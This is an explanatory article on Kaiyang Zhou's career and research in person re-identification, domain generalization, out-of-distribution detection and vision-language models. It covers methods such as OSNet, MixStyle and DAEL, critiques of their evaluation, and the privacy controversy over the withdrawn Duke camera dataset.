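# Kaiyang Zhou: career and research from person re-identification to robustness and vision-language models

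## Who is Kaiyang Zhou, and where has he worked?

Kaiyang Zhou (周锴阳) is a computer vision researcher and an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science at Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU). Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Zhou's earliest papers were about detecting people in images and summarizing long videos. During his doctorate he turned to person re-identification, the task of finding images of the same person taken by different cameras, and from there to the wider problem of models that fail on unfamiliar data. Since the early 2020s, a growing share of his work has been on models that handle images and language together.

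Zhou took his doctorate at the University of Surrey in the UK under Tao Xiang, worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, and then moved to Hong Kong. His home page lists software he has created, including Torchreid for re-identification, Dassl for training models across different kinds of data, and CoOp for adapting models of images and text.

### The problems he works on

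Person re-identification (re-ID) software usually takes one picture of someone from one camera and ranks pictures from other cameras by how closely they match. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Generalisable Omni-Scale Representations for Person Re-Identification*, give two reasons why this is hard. The same person can look very different from the front and from the back, especially with a backpack on, and two strangers can look almost identical at the distance typical of surveillance footage. Accuracy also usually drops a long way when a system moves to a new set of cameras, because the lighting, backgrounds and angles change.

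That last difficulty extends far beyond re-ID. A domain is a source of data with its own look or statistics, such as sketches, photographs or one camera network. In their survey *Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) formally define a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, meaning how often each kind of picture appears with each label. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Researchers call it domain shift when the domain changes. For example, a car detector trained on city streets may have to work on country roads, where the cars are much the same but nearly everything around them is different.

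Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a classifier for pictures of people scored 99.6% on the image collection it was trained on but only 11.8% on another.

One remedy is domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new domain using data from that domain, usually without labels. This works only if somebody can get the data in time. Domain generalization drops that requirement. The model learns from one or more domains and then has to work on a new one without any data from it. The survey traces the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues about software that sorts the cells in patients' blood samples. A classifier built on past patients did poorly on new ones, and nobody could collect each new patient's data in advance.

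Domain generalization is more ambitious and riskier than domain adaptation. In the survey's formal definition, a researcher has data from source domains and wants to minimize error on a target domain whose distribution differs from all of them. The definition doesn't limit how large that difference can be. Any method therefore relies on the assumption that patterns consistent across the source domains will also hold in the target, which fails if the target is unusual enough.

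Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input differs from the training data, so that the model does not have to force an answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. Unless it can reject the picture, it will label the selfie as a type of food. The paper's more serious example is a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters something absent from its training data.

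Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the categories stay the same, as when the food classifier gets a drawing of a hot dog. In semantic shift, the category is new, as with the selfie. A good system should recognise the drawn hot dog but reject the selfie. These aims are hard to combine, because a system that rejected everything unfamiliar would also reject the drawing.

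A vision-language model is trained on images and text together. The best-known example in this line of research is OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a written description. A user can therefore add a new category by typing its name, whereas an older classifier would need new labelled pictures.

### Bristol, London, Shenzhen and Surrey

Before his doctoral work, Zhou co-wrote a conference paper, *Detecting humans in RGB-D data with CNNs* (Zhou, Paiement and Mirmehdi, 2017), about finding people in images from cameras that record the distance to each point as well as its colour. They used the distances to pick out regions likely to contain a person, ran one neural network on the colour image and another on the depth image, and then combined the detections. The paper lists Zhou's affiliation as the University of Bristol, but his role there is unclear.

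*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Video Summarization with Diversity-Representativeness Reward* (Zhou, Qiao and Xiang, 2018) lists Zhou at both Queen Mary University of London, where Xiang then worked, and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Yu Qiao worked.

The paper was about shortening a video automatically while keeping what matters. People disagree about what matters, so there is no single correct summary for a program to copy. Zhou and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs instead of showing it correct ones. Their network takes in numerical features of every frame, processes the sequence forwards and backwards, and gives each frame a probability of being selected. It then draws a set of frames at random according to those probabilities. A formula scores the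 set, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely.

The score adds two quantities. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between pairs of chosen frames. Representativeness rises as the average distance from each frame of the video to its nearest chosen frame falls. Two details kept the formula from going wrong:

- Choosing more frames would raise the reward by itself, so the researchers added a penalty that held the share of selected frames near a fixed level.
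- They counted any two frames more than about ten seconds apart as completely dissimilar, because a view that returns late in a video may matter to the story.

They tested the method on two collections of videos with human judgements of what to keep. They measured the overlap between automatic and human summaries using the F-score, which has a maximum of 100.

| Method | SumMe (25 videos) | TVSum (50 videos) |
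|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method without summary labels | 39.1 | 51.7 |
| Same network, trained only on human-chosen frames | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| Diversity reward only | 40.5 | 56.2 |
| Representativeness reward only | 40.7 | 56.9 |
| Both rewards, no labels | 41.4 | 57.6 |
| Both rewards plus labels | 42.1 | 58.1 |

The gain over the earlier method is large on TVSum, but on SumMe it is 2.3 points across 25 videos, which is weak evidence. Training with the reward beat training on human choices alone, as the researchers had expected, and adding labels to the reward helped a little more. The method worked without labels only in the sense that nobody had to label summaries. Its frame features came from GoogLeNet, a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large set of photographs annotated by people.

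By October 2019 both men were at Surrey, according to *Torchreid* (Zhou and Xiang, 2019), their paper on the re-ID library. Xiang therefore moved from Queen Mary sometime between the two papers, but the exact date is unclear. Zhou received his doctorate from Surrey in 2020 with a thesis on adaptation and generalization across domains.

Xiang worked with Zhou on the video summarizer, re-ID and most of the early papers about domain shift. He is now professor of computer vision and machine learning at the University of Surrey, according to the university's *Professor Tao Xiang*. Yongxin Yang, also at Surrey, joined them for the re-ID network OSNet and several domain generalization methods. Andrea Cavallaro of Queen Mary was a co-author on OSNet.

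Qiao continued to work with Zhou well after the summarizer. According to Zhou's *Publications*, he worked with Zhou, Yang and Xiang on MixStyle, a 2021 method for domain generalization, and he also worked on the domain generalization survey. By the time of the survey, Qiao was also at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### Singapore and Hong Kong

At NTU, Zhou was a research fellow in S-Lab, where, according to his home page, he worked with Ziwei Liu and Chen Change Loy. He had probably arrived by 2021, because MMLab@NTU's *Team*, the membership page of Loy's research group, includes him among the group's outstanding reviewers that year for ICCV, a computer vision conference. The page also lists his departure in 2023 and his project as domain generalization and data-efficient learning (learning from few labelled examples).

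Loy had worked with Zhou's supervisor, Xiang, years earlier. They published a paper with Shaogang Gong in 2009 on relating activity across several cameras, and Loy received his doctorate from Queen Mary in 2010. According to MMLab@NTU, he was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong from 2013 to 2018, before joining NTU. Liu has a doctorate from the same university. Zhou's coauthors on the domain generalization survey included Xiang and Qiao, from his doctoral years, and Liu and Loy, from Singapore.

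Liu and Loy co-authored CoOp and its successor, Zhou's best-known papers from his years at NTU, as well as a paper on a method for domain generalization with few labels. Zhou also worked with Loy on object detection, which involves locating and naming the things in an image.

Jingkang Yang, another NTU researcher, also co-wrote both prompt-learning papers. Prompt learning adapts a vision-language model by training the numbers that stand for a prompt's words while the model stays fixed. But Yang worked with Zhou mainly on out-of-distribution detection. In computer vision, the first author has usually done most of the work. Zhou is first author of OSNet, MixStyle and CoOp, but Yang is first author of the detection survey and OpenOOD, a shared set of tests for detection methods, so the detection work shouldn't be treated as mainly Zhou's.

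Zhou went from NTU to HKBU. The 2023 date on the NTU page fits a move that year, but exactly when he started in Hong Kong is unclear. In an undated interview for HKBU's *Meet Our Rising Stars*, he describes his main current project as software that can follow long videos and answer questions about them as they play. He has thus returned to video, which he was summarizing in 2018 with very different tools. He has also returned to reinforcement learning, now to train models that reason about images.

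### Editorial work and citations

Zhou is an associate editor of the *International Journal of Computer Vision* (IJCV), one of the main journals in the field. According to HKBU, he has been on the journal's editorial board since 2023. That year he also wrote, with Liu and three others, the guest editorial for an IJCV special issue on the promises and dangers of large vision models.

Zhou regularly serves as an area chair for CVPR, ECCV, NeurIPS and ICLR, which are among the largest conferences in computer vision and machine learning. An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of submissions and recommends which ones to accept. Earlier, he was a reviewer, and MMLab@NTU lists him as an outstanding reviewer for ICCV in 2021 and ECCV in 2022.

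His citation count has grown quickly. In a biography from about 2022, Zhou and colleagues put it at more than 1,600, citing Google Scholar. Zhou (2025) gave a figure of over 9,000 in *Foundations of Vision-Language Models*, for a lecture at a winter school on biometrics, and by April 2026 his home page gave over 15,000. These are his own totals, and they include surveys and papers that other people led. They are good evidence that many researchers use or discuss work with his name on it, but weaker evidence of how much of that work he did. HKBU also mentions that he is on Stanford University's list of the top 2% of scientists, but that ranking is based on citation data, so it adds little to these totals.

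## Why did person re-identification lead him to distribution shift?

A re-ID system has to match people who were not in its training data, so it has to compare pictures rather than choose from a fixed list of names. Most systems turn each picture of a person into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes how the person looks. Two pictures are a likely match if their vectors are close together.

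Zhou's main network for this task is OSNet, short for omni-scale network. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Omni-Scale Feature Learning for Person Re-Identification*, trained it as a classifier, with one category for each person in the training set. For matching, they dropped the categories and used the 512 numbers from the layer just below them. The software ranks candidates by the distance between their vectors and that of the search picture, called the query. For vectors a and b, the distance is

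d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₅₁₂ − b₅₁₂)²]

In the later journal version, Zhou and colleagues used cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths.

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches whose first result shows the right person. It doesn't depend on the rest of the list, so researchers usually also report mean average precision (mAP), which is high only when all the pictures of the person are near the top.

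### OSNet's building block

Some differences between people are small, such as trainers instead of sandals, while others involve the whole body. The hardest cases require looking at both at once. A logo may look like many other patterns, and white T-shirts are common in summer, but a white T-shirt with that logo on the front may identify one person.

OSNet is a stack of six similar blocks, and each block passes its input through four parallel streams. The first stream has one filtering layer, which covers a 3×3 patch of the block's input. The others stack two, three and four such layers and cover 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 patches. A small network called the aggregation gate then computes how much weight each stream should get. It averages each of a stream's channels (grids of numbers that record where some pattern appears) over the whole image and turns the averages into weights between 0 and 1, one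 per channel. The block's output is

y = x + G(x¹) ⊙ x¹ + G(x²) ⊙ x² + G(x³) ⊙ x³ + G(x⁴) ⊙ x⁴

where x is the input, x¹ to x⁴ are the outputs of the four streams, G is the gate and ⊙ means multiplying each channel by its weight. The weights depend on the picture, so a small logo can count for a lot in one image and very little in another.

Zhou and colleagues tested these choices on Market1501, a standard re-ID dataset with six cameras. Rank-1 accuracy was 86.5% with one stream, 91.7% with two and 93.6% with four. Adding up four streams without a gate gave 92.0%, so most of the gain came from looking at several sizes. The gate mattered more on MSMT17, a larger dataset with 15 cameras, where accuracy was 71.0% with it and 64.5% without.

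The network is also small, with 2.2 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), while rivals built on ResNet-50, a general-purpose image network, have more than 23.5 million. Much of the reduction comes from splitting each filtering layer into two smaller steps, one that mixes channels and one that combines neighbouring positions. With ordinary layers, the same design would have 6.9 million parameters. Re-ID datasets are fairly small, so a large network can memorize them instead of learning general patterns.

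OSNet has few parameters, but its four streams still require a lot of computation. In a test on ImageNet photographs, it needed 1,511 million multiply-and-add operations per image, about five times as many as MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. OSNet was more accurate, though, at 75.5% against 72.0%.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar cameras

By 2019, the usual tests left little room for improvement. Zhou and colleagues described scores on Market1501 and Duke, a dataset from eight cameras at Duke University, as saturated. The training and test pictures in these tests show different people but come from the same cameras.

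OSNet did far worse when it was tested on a different dataset from the one it trained on. Its rank-1 accuracy on Duke, the share of queries for which the first result was correct, was 88.7% when it trained on Duke but only 44.7% when it trained on Market1501.

Unlike the other training run, the one on Market1501 was shorter and randomly varied the pictures' colours instead of using random erasing, a standard re-ID technique that removes random rectangles from pictures. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. When Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, added random erasing to the cross-dataset test, accuracy on Duke's unfamiliar cameras fell from 44.7% to 36.2%.

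They also argue that each camera view is a separate domain, which makes re-ID inherently a cross-domain problem. An ordinary test hides much of the difficulty because the network has already trained on pictures from every camera used in the test.

Most domain generalization methods assumed that the categories stay the same when the domain changes, but in re-ID the people change too, so Zhou could not simply borrow one. He needed a method that dealt with how the images looked and did not depend on who was in them.

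### Instance normalization and OSNet-AIN

Zhou and colleagues put much of the difference between re-ID datasets down to style, meaning things like brightness, colour temperature and viewing angle. Instance normalization rescales each image's features by that image's own mean and spread, which removes much of its style. For a channel x, the formula is

IN(x) = γ · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β

Here μ(x) is the mean of the channel over all positions in that one image, and σ(x) is its standard deviation. The network learns γ and β during training and uses the same values for every image.

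Suppose a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6 at three positions, and a camera with more brightness and contrast turns them into 14, 18 and 22. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both cases, so the difference between the cameras disappears. Real cameras differ in less regular ways, and rescaling probably can't correct a change of angle. Rescaling can also remove useful information, such as the colour of someone's coat if the channel's overall level reflected it.

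The position of the normalization therefore matters. In a supplement to the 2019 paper, Zhou and colleagues placed it by hand in OSNet's lowest layers, following earlier work on a different task, and called the result OSNet-IBN. For the journal version of the paper, they automated the choice. Each of the six blocks had four options: no normalization, normalization just before the block adds its new features to its input, normalization just after, or both. This gave 4⁶ = 4,096 possible layouts, too many to train one by one.

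They instead trained one large network that contained all the options, each with an adjustable score. At every training step, the software picked an option for each block at random, favouring those with high scores. A hard choice between options provides no gradient for training, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax, which let them adjust the scores along with the rest of the network. At the end, they kept the highest-scoring option in each block. The resulting network, OSNet-AIN, has normalization in four of its six blocks, including some well above the lowest layers.

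| Rank-1 accuracy (%) | OSNet | OSNet-IBN (placed by hand) | OSNet-AIN (placed by search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Market1501, tested on Duke | 44.7 | 47.9 | 52.4 |
| Trained on Duke, tested on Market1501 | 52.2 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Trained and tested on Duke | 88.2 | – | 87.9 |
| Trained and tested on Market1501 | 94.8 | – | 94.2 |

The gains across datasets are large and the loss on the original dataset is small, though it is larger when measured by mAP, which fell from 76.7 to 74.2 on Duke and from 86.7 to 84.4 on Market1501. Zhou and colleagues expected some loss because normalization removes details that help on familiar cameras but hurt on new ones.

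The comparison also slightly favours the search, which ran on MSMT17, so the design of OSNet-AIN drew on a third dataset even when the final training used only one. The researchers ran the search four times and kept the layout that worked best across datasets, but it is unclear which ones. If they included Duke or Market1501, the reported gains are slightly overstated.

More training data helped at least as much as the new design. When OSNet-AIN trained on all of MSMT17 instead of Market1501, its accuracy on Duke rose from 52.4% to 71.1%. When the researchers trained on three datasets together and tested on a fourth, OSNet-AIN beat plain OSNet by only 0.8 points on Market1501 and 0.4 on Duke. On MSMT17, which was harder than the other large datasets in this test except CUHK03, normalization still added about seven points, but placing it by hand worked almost as well as using the search (39.8%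 against 40.2%). Varied training data seems to provide much of the same benefit as instance normalization.

Domain adaptation also still scored higher where it was possible. SSG, the best adaptation method in their comparison, reached 73.0% on Duke and 80.0% on Market1501. It was trained on the same small datasets as OSNet-AIN, plus unlabelled pictures from the target cameras.

### Torchreid

Comparing re-ID methods took a lot of work in the late 2010s. Researchers often released their code, but they used different programming languages and different ways of loading data and calculating scores. Zhou and Xiang wrote Torchreid to put the common parts in one place.

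Its data module loads 15 datasets, 11 of still images and four of video. Users can choose one or more for training and one or more for testing. The same ID number can refer to different people in different datasets, so the module renumbers the people and cameras when it combines them. The engine module runs the training and testing. It can train a network as a classifier, or train it to produce similar features for pictures of the same person and different features for pictures of different people. The models module contains general image networks and networks designed for re-ID, including OSNet. Many have trained weights that users can download.

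This arrangement lets users test a network on an unfamiliar dataset by changing little more than a name in the settings. Zhou and Xiang also included a tool that displays ranked search results, so users can see which people a network confuses with one another.

The early updates in Torchreid's *Releases* were mostly practical, such as a way to measure a model's size and how much computation it needs. Later ones increasingly dealt with domain shift. In November 2019, Zhou and Xiang added a way to load training pictures from the target dataset, for research on domain adaptation. The August 2020 update added tools that draw equal numbers of pictures from each camera or each dataset during training. The 2021 entries announced MixStyle, the domain generalization survey and the journal version of OSNet. One of these entries described generalization across datasets as "crucial in real-world applications".

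By April 2020, Zhou was also bringing ideas from the wider problem of domain shift back into his re-ID software, Torchreid. An update to its engine that month credited Dassl, his library for domain shift in general.

About six years after Zhou created it, Torchreid had 4,119 stars (bookmarks) and 1,125 forks (copies) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. These numbers show wide interest, but not how many people used it or what for.

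### Surveillance and the Duke data

Zhou and Xiang attributed interest in re-ID to demand for "intelligent surveillance and forensic applications". Zhou and his colleagues said they made OSNet small partly for city-wide surveillance with thousands of cameras, so that each camera could compute the vectors itself and send those to a central server instead of raw video. They also trained OSNet to recognise pedestrians' attributes, including gender, age and whether someone is wearing glasses.

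Unlike face recognition, re-ID can't rely on faces alone, because they are often too blurred in surveillance footage. OSNet also has to use clothing and other details. But a system that can follow people between cameras without a clear view of their faces raises its own privacy problems.

Some of these problems became public through the Duke data. In March 2014, researchers recorded 85 minutes of video from each of eight cameras on the Duke campus, capturing about 2,000 students, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). Duke's ethics board had approved recording in a defined indoor space and sharing the data only with researchers who asked for it, but the team recorded outdoors and put the data on a public website. Duke took the site down on 25 April 2019 because of a "significant deviation from the approved protocol", Michael Schoenfeld,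 a Duke vice president, told the newspaper.

Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the work, apologised in a 2019 letter in The Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke*. He wrote that posters at every entrance to the area had told people how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked for this.

The withdrawal followed an investigation by the researcher Adam Harvey and reporting by the *Financial Times*. Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, lists papers in which Chinese companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, and two Chinese military institutions used the data. He also found work linked to Microsoft and the US Department of Homeland Security. None of these projects were Zhou's.

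Zhou's experiments used DukeMTMC-reID, a version of the data that other researchers had adapted for re-ID. Researchers kept using such versions after Duke closed its site. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 later papers that used Duke data, at least 116 of them through adapted versions. Zhou's papers also kept using the data. Torchreid supported two Duke datasets in October 2019, and both MixStyle and the journal version of OSNet include results on Duke. Most of the cross-dataset tests of OSNet-AIN involve Duke, so other researchers cannot repeat them without the withdrawn data.

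The instructions in Torchreid's *Datasets* still direct users to the project's old address at Duke and have no warning about the withdrawal. The library's change log up to August 2022 doesn't mention it either. The instructions ask anyone who needs a replacement for a broken link to email Zhou with their name, institution and purpose, but this applies to all the datasets, and privacy isn't given as the reason. It is unclear whether Zhou has commented on the Duke case elsewhere.

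### The doctoral thesis

Zhou's 2020 thesis treats re-ID as a neglected case of domain shift, since most earlier research had dealt with image classification. Its first contribution is OSNet, and the other two, DDAIG and DAEL, move on from re-ID to general image classification. In DDAIG, a network generates training images that a classifier can still recognise but that fool a second classifier trained to tell the domains apart. DAEL combines what a model learns from several source domains and can also use unlabelled images from the target domain.

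## How did he try to make image models cope with unfamiliar data?

Zhou's methods try to prepare models for unknown domains by making better use of the domains available for training. DDAIG and MixStyle create new variations of the training data, and DAEL combines classifiers that each specialize in one domain.

### DDAIG

In *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation* (2020), Zhou, Yang and colleagues trained three neural networks together. The label classifier learns what an image shows, such as a dog or a guitar. The domain classifier learns which source the image came from, such as photographs or cartoons. The transformation network alters the image so that the label classifier still identifies what it shows but the domain classifier gets its source wrong.

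The altered image is

x̃ = x + s · T(x)

where x is the original, T(x) is a pattern of the same size produced by the transformation network, and s sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts T to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(label classifier's error on x̃) − (domain classifier's error on x̃)

Because of the minus sign, a change that hides the domain improves the score. The label classifier learns from the original and altered images with equal weight. An earlier method, CrossGrad, also altered images to hide the domain, but its changes looked like faint noise, while DDAIG's are plainly visible. In one picture of an elephant, DDAIG added green and pink to the background and strengthened the texture of the animal's body.

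The altered images helped only when used with the originals. When a classifier was trained on three of four digit collections and tested on the fourth, average accuracy was 73.7% with the originals alone, 72.9% with the altered images alone and 77.6% with both. DDAIG also raised OSNet's rank-1 accuracy on unfamiliar re-ID datasets by two to three points.

Changes in colour and texture help less with other kinds of shift. When Zhou and colleagues rotated the test digits by 50 degrees, accuracy was only 40.3%. It rose to 46.6% after they added a component that could also change an image's geometry.

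### DAEL

Many domain generalization methods look for features that all the source domains share. In *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020) argue that this throws away too much when the domains are very different. Photographs, paintings and rough drawings of aeroplanes may share only their shape, but texture could still help in a new domain.

DAEL therefore has a separate classifier, called an expert, for each source domain. The experts share the layers that extract features, which keeps the cost down. Each one first learns from the labelled images in its own domain. The experts also learn from one another. For a cartoon, for example, the cartoon expert gets a lightly altered copy, perhaps flipped or shifted, and the others get a heavily altered one. Training then pushes the average prediction of the others towards the cartoon expert's prediction. For an image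 x from domain i, with K experts in total, the penalty is

‖Eᵢ(a(x)) − (1/(K−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Eⱼ(A(x))‖²

Here E stands for an expert's predicted probabilities, a for light alteration and A for heavy alteration. Only the average has to match, so the experts can stay different and make up for one another's mistakes. For a new image, DAEL averages all the experts' predictions.

The same design works for domain adaptation. For each unlabelled target image, the software takes the most confident expert's prediction and, if the confidence is at least 95%, trains the average of all the experts' predictions to match it.

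Zhou and colleagues tested DAEL on DomainNet, which has about 600,000 images in 345 categories and six styles. DAEL averaged 48.7% accuracy, against 32.9% without adaptation and 46.5% for the best earlier method. This was still well below the 63.0% reached by a network trained on the target domain's own labels. DAEL did not help on Quickdraw, the style made up of simple drawings, where it scored 12.2%, against 13.3% without adaptation.

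### MixStyle

MixStyle takes only a few lines of code, while DDAIG needs an image generator and DAEL needs extra classifiers. MixStyle blends an image's style, which is carried by each channel's mean and spread, with another image's style, whereas instance normalization removes it.

During training, the software pairs each image x with another image x̃ from the same batch. For each channel, it calculates

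MixStyle(x) = γ · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β

γ = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃)

β = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃)

where μ is the channel's mean, σ is its standard deviation and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose a feature has the value 3 in a channel with mean 2 and spread 1. The partner's channel has mean 6 and spread 3, and λ is 0.9.

1. Removing the image's own style gives (3 − 2) / 1 = 1.
2. The blended spread is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.
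3. The blended mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4.
4. The new value is 1.2 × 1 + 2.4 = 3.6.

The feature is still one standard deviation above the mean, so the pattern within the channel survives while its overall level and contrast change. Because the label also stays the same, the network has to learn to recognize a dog in a slightly different style.

Zhou and colleagues usually drew λ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so one of the two styles tends to dominate. They applied MixStyle at random about half the time during training and never during testing. The software pairs each image with one from a different domain if the domains are known, and otherwise pairs images by shuffling the batch.

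Their main test used PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven categories and four styles. The network trained on three styles and was tested on the fourth. DDAIG and DAEL used the same test and the same type of network, ResNet-18.

| Accuracy on the unseen style (%) | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.0 | 75.9 | 96.0 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| DDAIG | 84.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 83.1 |
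| DAEL | 84.6 | 74.4 | 95.6 | 78.9 | 83.4 |
| MixStyle, domains unknown | 82.3 | 79.0 | 96.3 | 73.8 | 82.8 |
| MixStyle, domains known | 84.1 | 78.8 | 96.1 | 75.9 | 83.7 |

Most of the improvement is on art and sketches. Accuracy on photographs had little room to improve, probably in part because the network had already trained on ImageNet photographs. The three methods' averages are too close to rank them with confidence, but MixStyle is by far the simplest.

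MixStyle's effect depends heavily on where it is placed in the network. In ResNet-18, which has four blocks, accuracy when the domains were unknown was 80.1% with MixStyle after the first block, 81.6% after the first two and 82.8% after the first three. It fell to 75.6% with MixStyle after all four, well below the accuracy of ordinary training.

The network's early blocks mostly capture style, while the last one captures what the image shows. After the last block, the network averages each channel over the whole image and passes only those means to the classifier, so they have to identify the category. Blending the means of different images at that point can give a dog some of the features of a guitar while the image is still labelled "dog".

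MixStyle was less impressive elsewhere. On the digits, it averaged 76.5%, behind DDAIG's 77.6%. In re-ID, when OSNet was trained on Market1501 and tested on Duke, MixStyle raised its rank-1 accuracy from 44.7% to 47.5%, or to 48.2% with random pairing. OSNet-AIN, which uses instance normalization to remove style, had reached 52.4% from the same starting point, so removing style seems to work better than varying it for matching people across cameras.

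### Dassl and the survey

Zhou and colleagues built Dassl while working on DAEL, to run all the methods they were comparing on the same code. The name comes from domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Zhou's *Torchreid* had served a similar purpose for re-ID. On his website's *Software & Datasets* page, he describes Dassl as also covering domain generalization. It later became the base for MixStyle's image classification code and for CoOp.

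The DAEL paper also introduced miniDomainNet, a smaller version of DomainNet with about 140,000 small images, because training on the full dataset usually took several days of GPU time. miniDomainNet made it easier for researchers with less computing power to test their ideas.

The domain generalization survey sorts a decade of methods into eight groups. The largest is domain alignment, which makes features from different source domains statistically similar. Meta-learning methods hold back some source domains during training to simulate an unfamiliar one. Others add varied data, combine several models, or give the network an extra task, such as solving a jigsaw made from the image. DDAIG and MixStyle are in the group that adds varied data, and DAEL is in the group that combines models.

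The survey also records which methods need to know the domain of each training image. This matters in practice because images collected from the internet rarely divide neatly into domains.

Zhou and colleagues were sceptical of aligning features across source domains, because features that match there may still differ in a new domain. They also criticized standard tests such as PACS, in which the target domain differs from the source domains in style, just as they differ from one another. But a real system might train on photographs, art and sketches and then face objects from an unusual angle. The same criticism applies to the evidence for MixStyle, since PACS tests the kind of change that MixStyle imitates.

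### Does ordinary training work just as well?

The most serious challenge to this research was *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. They suspected that many reported gains came from differences in how researchers ran their experiments. To check, they compared eight specialized methods with ordinary training, which pools the source domains and minimizes the average error. They used seven datasets, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

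When settings were chosen using held-back images from the source domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best specialized method averaged 67.2%. Whether settings were chosen this way or in either of two other ways, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average.

None of the eight methods was Zhou's. His DDAIG appears only in a comparison with published results, where it had the best earlier score on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 67.5% with ordinary training, against 65.5% for DDAIG. But they used ResNet-50, a larger network than DDAIG's ResNet-18, and varied the training images more heavily, and they wrote that their result "does not refute prior work". In the DDAIG paper's own comparison on Office-Home, using the same network for both, DDAIG beat ordinary training by only 0.8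 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also criticized how researchers choose settings. Someone preparing for an unknown domain has no test images from it, so they cannot pick the settings that work best on those images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

In DDAIG's digit experiments, Zhou and colleagues tried four values for the strength of the alterations, and the accuracy they reported for each test collection matches the best of the four. The best value was different for every collection, and no single value gave an average above 76.8%, compared with the reported 77.6%. It is unclear how they chose the values. If they used the test results, the reported average is somewhat too high, though most of the gain over the 73.7% from ordinary training would remain.

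In their survey, Zhou and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that specialized methods often perform about the same as ordinary training when networks are larger and researchers search widely for good settings. They recommend testing several kinds of network and choosing settings the same way for every method.

MixStyle's gain on PACS is therefore well supported only for a small network with ordinary settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7% on PACS by carefully tuning ordinary training on ResNet-50, higher than any result in the table above. But a larger network does not always remove the benefit. In the re-ID test, MixStyle raised ResNet-50's rank-1 accuracy on Duke from 35.4% to 43.3%, although that test did not include such an extensive search for the best ordinary training.

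Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned whether the datasets were realistic, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more useful tests.

### Recognising what a model does not know

DDAIG, DAEL and MixStyle are designed to help a model give the right answer for an unfamiliar image, while out-of-distribution detection deals with images for which none of the model's possible answers is correct.

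Several research communities had worked on versions of this problem under different names. Yang and colleagues' survey of out-of-distribution detection brought five of these versions into one scheme. It distinguished them by whether the change is in appearance or category, whether the familiar data has one category or several, whether the system must also classify familiar items, and whether it sees all the data at once.

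| Task | What the system should flag | Must it also classify familiar items? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | A changed appearance, such as a defect in a factory product, or a new category | No |
| Novelty detection | A new category, often to learn from later | No |
| Open set recognition | A new category | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Usually a new category | Usually |
| Outlier detection | Anything unlike the majority, with all the data available from the start | No |

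The scheme shows that researchers in some of these fields were working on nearly the same problem. Open set recognition and out-of-distribution detection, when applied to image classification, differ mainly in how researchers test them. Tests of open set recognition usually split one dataset into known and unknown categories, while tests of out-of-distribution detection take the unknown images from other datasets. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) later used the scheme as the starting point for a survey of newer models.

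*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turned the scheme into a shared set of tests, with nine benchmarks and 35 methods in one code library. Researchers had often reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and scores on some older tests were above 99%, which left almost no room for improvement.

OpenOOD separates near tests from far ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the near images are other small pictures of objects, and the far ones include handwritten digits and textures. A detector could reject a digit just because it looks different, so the near test is a better measure of whether it recognises new categories. The researchers also removed 1,207 supposedly unfamiliar pictures from one near set because they showed CIFAR-10 categories.

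Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than an unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. Methods that add a score to an already trained classifier generally did at least as well as methods that require special training. The simplest of these rejects an image if the classifier's highest predicted probability is too low. Training on extra examples of unfamiliar images did not show a clear benefit.

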